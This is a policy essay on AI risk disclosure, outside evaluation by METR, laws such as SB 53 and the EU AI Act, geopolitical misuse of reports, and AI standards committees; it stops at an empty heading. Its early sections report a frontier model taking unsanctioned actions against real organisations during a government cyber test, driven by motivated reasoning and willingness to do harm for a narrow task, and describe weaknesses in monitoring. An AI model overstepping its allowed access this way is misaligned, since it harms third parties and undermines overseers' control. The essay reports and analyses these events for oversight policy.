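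Some learning did follow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests but no longer is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

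However, developers do not always draw the right lesson from their own accidents. Anthropic first told Congress that the break-ins were best explained by the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Another laboratory that acted on the first explanation would have checked its network settings but not its models.

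### Outside checks on safety claims

The best evidence on outside checking comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" in February. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one.

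Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or the training. This argument is much less reassuring than the company's, because it gets weaker every time the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

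Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and no way of knowing it. Outsiders still can't tell how much worse the monitoring is than it looked.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to METR, Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions. In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) noted low-severity misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment had missed.

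Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but also redacted the findings much more heavily. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

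A committee of the British Parliament then asked to see the redacted material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic has a serious reason for refusing, since publishing the evidence could make the public less safe if it would help rivals automate their own research. But Anthropic also gains commercially from keeping it secret, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is dangerous. One compromise would be to give a public body confidential access. Another might eventually be to use technical methods that prove a fact about the material without revealing the rest.

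Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators publish as much raw evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are any good. She also argues that publication is the main way competitors learn safety methods from each other, since private exchanges are socially and legally difficult. Her approach works well for monitoring methods that other companies could copy, but badly for the evidence Anthropic withheld in November.

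Other critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But its published reviews are fairly tough on Anthropic, which counts against the charge that it is too close to the company. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all worked with METR on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they did so voluntarily. A company with something to hide could refuse, and SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation.

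### Accountability for broken promises

When a company publishes its promises, outsiders can hold it to them. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. But the company writes the framework itself, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thinks this has already happened. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the new document has no binding provisions on internal use. He also objects that the main policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, which may be true, but flexibility also makes a commitment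 much harder to break.

Companies can reveal little by making vague promises or by publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much they publish. Companies get a point for each of 100 items they disclose, covering how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the items and companies covered. The index doesn't measure whether the published information is true or whether the models are safe, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models are the safest.

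Outsiders still know little about how well developers comply with the new laws. The reports that California and the European Commission receive are confidential, and California has not yet published its first annual overview. The public can compare the frameworks that companies publish, but until officials release more information or take a company to court, it can't easily find out whether companies follow them.

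Anthropic's 186-page August report was substantive and contained embarrassing admissions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights one case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points to a worse admission: filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. Most press coverage had led with the new misalignment rating instead. Journalists have a strong incentive to find the worst item in a report, so if most of them led with something else, an overworked official could easily miss it.

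### Fewer surprises between states

If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, the victim's government may think that another state has attacked it. A quick message that the intrusion was an accident, with enough detail to identify and stop it, could prevent a crisis. The foreign government would need to know the time of the intrusion, the affected systems and whom to contact, but not the model's design or the names of the laboratory's other clients. Claude models entered other organisations' systems by mistake in 2026, so the risk of accidental intrusion is not just hypothetical.

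Notice of a sudden jump in AI ability could also help, because a government that learns of it from its own spies may assume the worst. But the same notice could prompt a rival to speed up, which is why Charnock and colleagues would keep some computing figures out of public reports. A notice of an accident is less likely to have this effect because it describes something both sides want to stop. One state can also send it without having agreed on anything else.

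There is very little evidence on whether such notices work for AI, because no treaty requires developers to report to an international body. To be useful, a notice also has to be believed by the government that receives it. An incident channel between the United States and China would be most useful in a crisis, when each would have the most reason to suspect a trick. Regular reports of small incidents might build some trust beforehand.

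### What has disclosure achieved in other industries?

The most encouraging evidence comes from pollution reporting. In 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. When the government published the first figures, plant by plant, in 1989, the companies concerned lost an average of about $4.1 million in market value in a day, according to a study of share prices by James Hamilton. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 firms whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than other firms in their industries.

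Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. But factories estimated their own releases, and some of the reported drop may not have happened. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with data from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always detect the large drops factories reported.

Research on restaurant hygiene grades shows how weaker evidence can make disclosure look effective. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The result became a standard example of disclosure that works. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect disappeared.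 A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions later fell across the region, including in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

Pollution reports were easier to compare than AI reports are, because a pound of lead is the same at every factory. Investors and neighbours could compare plants without reading a long report. Frontier developers describe their risks in their own words, and two companies that both report "low" risk may mean different things. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, but many measure ability rather than danger, and the most capable models get nearly everything right on some of them. Counts of confirmed incidents, or of training changes that no human reviewed, would come closer to a common unit like pounds of lead. Even these would need something like the air monitors, because a company that looks harder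 for incidents will find more and appear less safe.

### Can the people who receive the reports prevent the harm?

Guha and colleagues call a rule mismatched when it doesn't address the harm that prompted it. Disclosure rules are especially prone to this because requiring a document is politically easier than deciding who should do what with it. If the fear is that a released model will help someone make a pathogen, the officials who could prevent harm need the test results before release, so a report published that day comes too late. A label for consumers does nothing to keep a company from losing control of an internal model. In some cases another measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would do more good than any report on AI.

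Staffing is a further constraint. To judge a developer's claim about its monitoring system, a regulator needs people who could build or break such a system, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. Regulators could borrow expertise from evaluators such as METR, but Cotra acknowledges that evaluators have limited capacity too. A regulator that can't assess the reports it already has would not benefit from more of them. A short list of questions, like the four that Charnock and colleagues put first, would suit it better than a 186-page document.

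Legal powers matter as much as expertise. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, but Model 2 was never on the market. California's emergency office receives summaries of the risks from internal models, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a company to stop using one. If a summary was alarming, the office could alert other agencies and try to persuade the company to stop. The Attorney General could sue if the company had lied or failed to follow its own framework, but not simply because the model was dangerous.

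## How could disclosure help powerful states monitor rivals, and who says it does?

A report on a dangerous AI model may be much more useful to a trade ministry or an intelligence service than to a safety office that can't order a company to stop using the model. A powerful state could use disclosure against a rival in four main ways: it could work out the rival's capacity from the reports, use them to target export controls or attacks, write rules that restrict the rival more than itself, or gain influence over the body that holds the data.

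### Panopticons and chokepoints

The usual terms for this come from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They observed that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it. The state can see what passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect" after a prison in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect."

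One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks founded in the 1970s to make international payments easier. It carries messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for payments to terrorists. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon, and terrorism was a real danger to the public. A system can therefore acquire a new use decades later even if nobody lied about its original purpose.

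AI reports could be used the same way. A regulator that collects them from developers in many countries would be an information hub, and advanced chips and access to the best models are already chokepoints. But the panopticon effect depends on authority over the hub, and American officials have no right to read what a Chinese company files in Beijing. As long as developers report mainly to their own governments, a foreign rival learns little unless officials share the reports or spies steal them.

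### Reading a rival's capacity from a report

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. It says nothing about its chips, but a rival can estimate how many it used:

1. Sixty days is 60 × 86,400 = 5,184,000 seconds.
2. The run therefore averaged 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5,184,000, or about 9.65 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
3. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, delivers 4 × 10¹⁴.
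4. The run needed 9.65 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or about 241,000 chips.

A speed of 10¹⁵ is about right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chips implied |
|---|---|
| None | 241,000 |
| 30% use instead of 40% | 322,000 |
| 50% use instead of 40% | 193,000 |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast | 96,000 |
| 90 days instead of 60 | 161,000 |

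Even a rough chip count is useful. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 241,000 of them need about 340 megawatts, a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Analysts can look for a site of that size in satellite images and compare the chip count with the country's known chip imports. If they had thought the developer owned 100,000 such chips, they would now suspect smuggling, a new domestic supplier or rented computing abroad.

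A rival can also do the calculation in reverse. If it already knows from sales records that the developer used 300,000 chips, it can work out that the developer used only about 32% of their capacity. That percentage is a measure of engineering skill, which is much harder to observe by satellite than a building is.

The estimate gives only a minimum for the number of chips the developer has, since others may have been running experiments or serving customers, and it doesn't show how good the model is. But the EU can demand technical documentation that includes both numbers used in the estimate, operations and training time. A safety regulator needs the number of operations to apply a threshold, but it is less obvious why it needs the training time.

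### Aiming export controls and attacks

The closest thing to a real case came in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that customers in allied countries, including governments, got no notice.

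The ability to find severe software flaws reportedly prompted the directive. Anthropic had itself disclosed this ability when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, so the disclosure that gave software makers a head start may also have helped persuade the government to cut foreigners off.

This episode only partly supports the control rationale. Anthropic had disclosed the ability voluntarily, American officials could have learned of it from their own tests, and the directive affected allies as well as rivals. No one used a foreign developer's report to sanction that developer. But the episode gives every developer a reason to be less candid about dangerous abilities, which harms safety whatever the Commerce Department intended.

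A mandatory report could be more useful for choosing targets than Anthropic's announcement. The EU's Model Report covers a developer's plans for the next six months, so a trade ministry that obtained it could time a chip restriction for just before a big training run. A thief would be more interested in the section on security, and a saboteur in the cluster locations that the American order of 2023 required. Leaked locations would stay useful for longer than leaked passwords, because a company can't easily move a data centre.

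### Rules that bind others more

States have long used limits on weapons to gain an edge as well as to keep the peace. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three purposes in the historical record. The first is disarmament, which shrinks arsenals and weakens the interests that support them. The second is stability, which means limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first. The third is advantage over states that negotiators consider dangerous. Policymakers have often pursued several of these at once, and Maurer argues that all three contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

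A state can seek an advantage openly by setting a stricter limit for its rival, as the United States and Britain did between the world wars when they imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan. It can also do so less obviously, by proposing an equal limit on something the rival needs more. For example, Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A law requiring developers to report everything users did with their models would apply equally to American and Chinese companies, but it would mostly hurt the Chinese ones, because a company can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

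A high compute threshold has roughly the opposite effect, because American companies carry out most of the largest training runs. That counts against the idea that current thresholds are an American tool for restraining China. A reporting duty that covers only new runs can still favour the leader, which can keep quiet about its existing models while a follower has to announce its attempt to catch up. Military exemptions can also favour one state over another if it can move sensitive work into them more easily.

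Maurer points out that seeking advantage isn't always cynical. If some states are more likely than others to start a war, keeping them weaker may make war less likely. An American official who thinks China is the more dangerous state could want reports on Chinese AI for this reason and sincerely call them a safety measure. A Chinese official who thinks the United States is more dangerous could say the same about American AI.

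### Hosting and staffing the body that holds the data

No international body holds developers' secrets yet, but governments already argue about who should run the bodies that exist. The host state has an advantage because it issues the visas and its intelligence service operates on its own territory. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

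China will host the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders.

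Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that speakers at a July meeting of policy experts called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. The absence of the United States matters more for monitoring than the choice of city, because even if WAICO began to collect reports from its members' developers, Beijing would learn almost nothing about American laboratories.

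Appointments to a new UN scientific panel on AI have already caused a dispute. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, Ukraine abstained and its representative objected to Russia's nominee. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), he said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The panel's job is to summarise existing research. If its members could read confidential reports about frontier models, governments would presumably fight much harder over the seats.

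### The United States

The United States, the leading AI power, is also the most vocal opponent of international oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the United States as the only country that pushed back at the UN that month.

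The Americans then forced a recorded vote on the scientific panel. Their representative, unusually frank about rivalry, called the panel an overreach and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. They lost by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with them. Here the most powerful state feared that others would use international rules to restrain it, whereas critics of disclosure usually picture a powerful state using those rules to restrain weaker ones.

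The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and took the same position there. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the United States was trying to stop anyone from building an institution that could write rules, rather than proposing different rules.

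All 20 members endorsed the resulting "Carolina Principles", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The principles recommend using each sector's existing rules where appropriate and adding new regulation only for novel problems. The agreement isn't strong evidence that other governments have adopted the American view. Canada had signalled beforehand that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, and a government that wants incident reporting for AI agents could call those agents a novel problem. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

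President Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing, but that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation". He has often warned that such rules could hold America back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

These objections are to international authority over AI in general, not specifically to the risk that someone would use developers' reports to spy. But a government that rejects a panel of scientists who summarise research is unlikely to accept a foreign inspector in a data centre.

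The American government asks more of others than it accepts for itself. In the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN, American diplomats rejected UN control of AI in the name of national sovereignty, then urged all states to hold violators of arms control treaties accountable. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because states have agreed to those treaties and the United States has agreed to no such treaty on AI. Still, a country that has to open its nuclear plants to inspectors may wonder why American AI laboratories should be exempt.

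The US government has sought an early look at frontier models and, at least for a time, decided which foreigners could use them, while insisting that no international body should have any authority over American AI. New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that in New Delhi in February, Kratsios rejected global governance and urged other countries to build on American technology. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. According to Brookings, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. That same month the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic obtain licences.

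### China

The Chinese government officially made the control argument in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that disrupt the supply chain. The target was plainly American chip controls rather than disclosure, but the argument would also apply to a disclosure group whose members could deny chips to outsiders.

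Beijing's alternative is governance centred on the UN. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control at the Shenzhen talks. Chinese diplomats also stress help for developing countries. After the February vote, China's representative asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building (help with skills, computing and infrastructure) as a "core issue".

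China has good reasons to prefer the UN. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where China often works with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries. China also has a veto in the Security Council. A UN body would therefore be much harder to turn against China than a group of American allies would be.

China supports oversight, but its positions so far do not commit it to show foreign officials anything about its own laboratories. Chinese developers file with their own internet regulator, China did not sign September's call for mandatory testing and shared incident reports, and the known aims of WAICO include no reporting duty. The experts at the July meeting disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers had already begun to take catastrophic risk seriously or would do so only after seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people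 can).

### States without frontier developers

A country with no frontier developer has almost nothing to report, so it worries more about the chokepoint than the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They argue that everyone else has access only as a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw within days.

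Even friendly governments took the June directive as a warning. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with 24 signatories. Many of them have since sought reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to the experts Brookings convened. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guaranteed access, run open-weight models on their own hardware and pool resources with their neighbours.

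These governments also have different priorities from many safety advocates. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, governments put capacity-building first, while nearly every other group put safety first. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress. A reporting system would help these governments little unless they could read the reports. For example, a health ministry that relies on a foreign model would find reports of the model's failures more useful than the date of the next training run.

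Richer countries without many frontier developers have been keener on oversight. Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that Germany and Canada were among the governments behind September's call for a global body, an idea that resembles one of Anthropic's proposals. Their position may be sincere, but it also places little burden on them, because they would gain a seat on the body while other countries' companies did most of the reporting.

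### The companies

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public proposals of five large developers. All five would give the American government some information or access, but they differ a lot on who else should get it.

| Company | What the government would get | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Models to test, with power to block a release; notice of stolen weights within 15 days | Yes, perhaps with auditors assigned at random |
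| **OpenAI** | Models for a federal testing centre; incident reports | Yes, required by law |
| **Google** | A developer's own certification, sent to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly, at first on whether the company followed its own process |
| **Microsoft** (2023) | Advance notice of large training runs; licence applications | As part of licensing |
| **Meta** | Partly trained models and technical staff, during training | Not mentioned |

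Anthropic also suggests a treaty with China to slow AI systems that improve themselves, modeled on the Cold War talks that limited Soviet and American missiles. Each side would need a way to know what the other was training, so Anthropic is in effect proposing that rivals agree to monitor each other.

Meta relies most openly on geopolitics. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. He has a point, because slow reviews do have drawbacks. But the same argument could be made against almost any rule that takes time, as long as there is a rival. It would also suit a company that simply disliked scrutiny.

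Meta's offer to give the US government half-trained models weakens the excuse, because it shows the company isn't trying to hide them from the state. Meta could also let independent auditors see safety results in confidence without revealing anything to China, but its proposal doesn't mention outside audits. Foreign governments would probably find the offer more alarming than a public safety report, because it would involve American officials in the training process without giving anyone else any information.

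Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about how dangerous a new model is are partly marketing, since the industry constantly needs investors. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence both when a company says its model is too dangerous to discuss and when it says the race with China is too close for delay.

### Would rivals learn all this anyway?

One objection to the control argument is that states already watch one another without mandatory reports. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. Governments can also monitor rivals without theft, by testing the models they release. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and a week later British and American government testers published an assessment of its hacking abilities,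 though no law had required Moonshot to tell either government anything. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

A report adds less to a rival's knowledge than critics sometimes imply, at least when the rival has good spies and satellites. It could still be more reliable than stolen information, because a company can be fined for lying to its regulator. It would most help states with weak intelligence services. If an international body shared the same short report with all its members, Kenya would gain more from it than the United States, which is the opposite of what proponents of the control argument would expect. If the reports went only to Washington or Beijing, the gap between what powerful and weaker states know would widen.

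Supporters of a neutral body go further and argue that it could replace more dangerous surveillance. A government with a credible count of its rival's large training runs would have less reason to break into a laboratory, or to assume the worst and speed up its own work. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI agreements would need verification technology because countries may not trust each other (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

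A neutral AI body probably wouldn't stop governments from spying on each other, though. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means they used to check on each other. They kept spying in other ways until the Soviet Union collapsed. A neutral body would more likely give governments a way to check their spies' claims, which could matter a great deal if the spies were wrong.

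## What do standards committees learn from developers?

Engineers from American, Chinese and European technology companies already sit on the same AI standards committees. They learn a lot there about what their rivals want from the rules, but normally very little about their rivals' unpublished models. A new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch could change that, because it might also test models.

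A technical standard sets out agreed methods or requirements, such as how to test a product or what a safety report should contain. Two committees matter most for AI. SC 42, part of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes standards for use worldwide. JTC 21, part of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and JTC 21 had published 18, with dozens more in progress at each, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

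### How a draft becomes a standard

A company can take part in either committee only through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. It joins that body, usually for a fee, and the body can then send the company's employee as an expert. Experts in a working group write a draft and revise it until they reach a consensus, and then the national bodies vote. In ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, and a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In the European system, larger countries' votes count for more.

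The papers that committees circulate are mostly drafts, comments on drafts and ballot results, and members can't freely pass them to outsiders. JTC 21's participants also promise not to reveal the names or employers of others at a meeting, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

Standards are voluntary, but a law can give them legal force. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show the authorities that it does, so most will probably follow the standard. Officials from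 the Commission's AI Office sit in the working groups and check the drafts against the original request, according to the Council of the EU.

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but the work is more than a year late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if an earlier ballot, the Enquiry, had gone well. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published its standard for quality management, but those for risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Neither the standards nor these rules cover the heaviest duties on frontier developers, for which the EU relies on its Code of Practice.

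### What companies hand over

Three kinds of information pass between companies and the standards system.

| Information | Who sees it | Compulsory? | Unpublished model details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert contributions**: draft text, comments, examples from company practice | Other committee members, including rivals | No | Only if the company offers them |
| **Patent declarations**: whether a company will license a patent that the standard needs | The public | Participants should declare patents they know about | Very unlikely |
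| **Conformity evidence**: documents and test results showing that a product meets a standard | The company itself, an outside assessor or a regulator | Yes, if a law or contract requires it | Often |

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and that companies submit their internal policies as a basis for the text. A policy on testing reveals something about how a company works, but the company chooses what to submit. Its objections may reveal more. If a laboratory fought hard against a rule that a human must approve every change to its training code, the other members might guess that its staff no longer approved every change.

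Patent declarations reveal less. ISO and IEC ask participants to point out any patent or pending application they know a draft would depend on. The owner then declares whether it will license the patent free of charge, on reasonable terms or not at all. If it refuses, the committee has to revise the draft so that it doesn't depend on the patent. An owner willing to license doesn't have to list the patents. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months anyway, so a rival would gain at most a short head start.

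Conformity evidence can contain secrets, but companies don't send it to the committee. Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. An independent assessor does this for some biometric systems, and the AI Act lets that assessor see the training data and, as a last resort, the trained model. Assessors have a duty of confidentiality, but they also help to write standards. DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, has two people linked to JTC 21. An assessor who knew a client's weaknesses could in theory use that knowledge in a drafting session, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

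A law requiring developers to report to a standards committee would therefore be new, and probably a mistake if the reports were confidential, because many of the people reading them would work for the developer's competitors. The committees are better suited to designing the reports than to receiving them.

### Comparable tests and reports

Standardizing reports is useful for safety because developers currently describe their risks in their own words. SC 42 is writing one standard on the data that an AI incident report should contain (ISO/IEC 25870) and a series on how to test AI (ISO/IEC 42119). If every laboratory recorded incidents the same way, regulators in different countries could compare the figures and spot faults that several models share. The report template can be public even if the completed reports are secret. Rival states could also agree on a test without showing each other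 the results, which makes such cooperation much easier than exchanging reports.

The weakness of standards is that they tend to regulate procedures rather than outcomes. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this can make outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every required step to find bias in its data and still sells a biased system. Similarly, a frontier developer could follow a testing standard and still miss an important ability in its model.

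JTC 21 has already fought over one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI. Large American companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The Commission found that it didn't fit, partly because ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own profits. The dispute held up the work for more than a year. The experts then agreed to go through the text line by line, and in 2026 JTC 21 published a separate standard, EN 18286.

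### Who writes the standards?

The committees don't publish membership lists, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other sites for people who claimed to take part in JTC 21. It found 143, of whom 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one.

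This is a partial sample. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports over 300, from more than 20 countries. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may also be more likely to work for companies. But membership lists from national bodies show a similar pattern. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

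A large company can also join several national bodies at once. One unnamed expert described seeing people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, so this doesn't give Microsoft three votes, but being present when the national committee decides helps. The public can't see how each country voted on a draft, so outsiders can't tell how often attending wins a company votes.

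The influence of big companies is much clearer in these figures than that of any one state. Over half of the corporate representatives identified at JTC 21 worked for European firms, nearly a quarter worked for American firms, and the only four from a Chinese company worked for Huawei. At SC 42, the chair in January 2025 was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, while the American National Standards Institute ran the secretariat. SC 42 would therefore be an unlikely tool for either country to use against the other.

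Governments try to influence who takes part. The EU left its third standards body, ETSI, out of the AI Act work, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. This is some evidence for the control rationale, although the EU was concerned about who would write the rules, not who would learn secrets. Leaving ETSI out had a limited effect. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and company employees had edited six of the seven such texts that named an editor.

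The Commission accepts that industry has a majority and considers this natural for highly technical work. In its reply to the investigation, it explained that it helps fund groups representing workers, consumers, small businesses and the environment (European Commission, 2025). These groups can speak but not vote. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive. The push to finish the standards has probably made the imbalance worse. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that CEN and CENELEC asked for small drafting groups of "already active experts", which favours organisations that can afford full-time staff.

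### Huawei and American export controls

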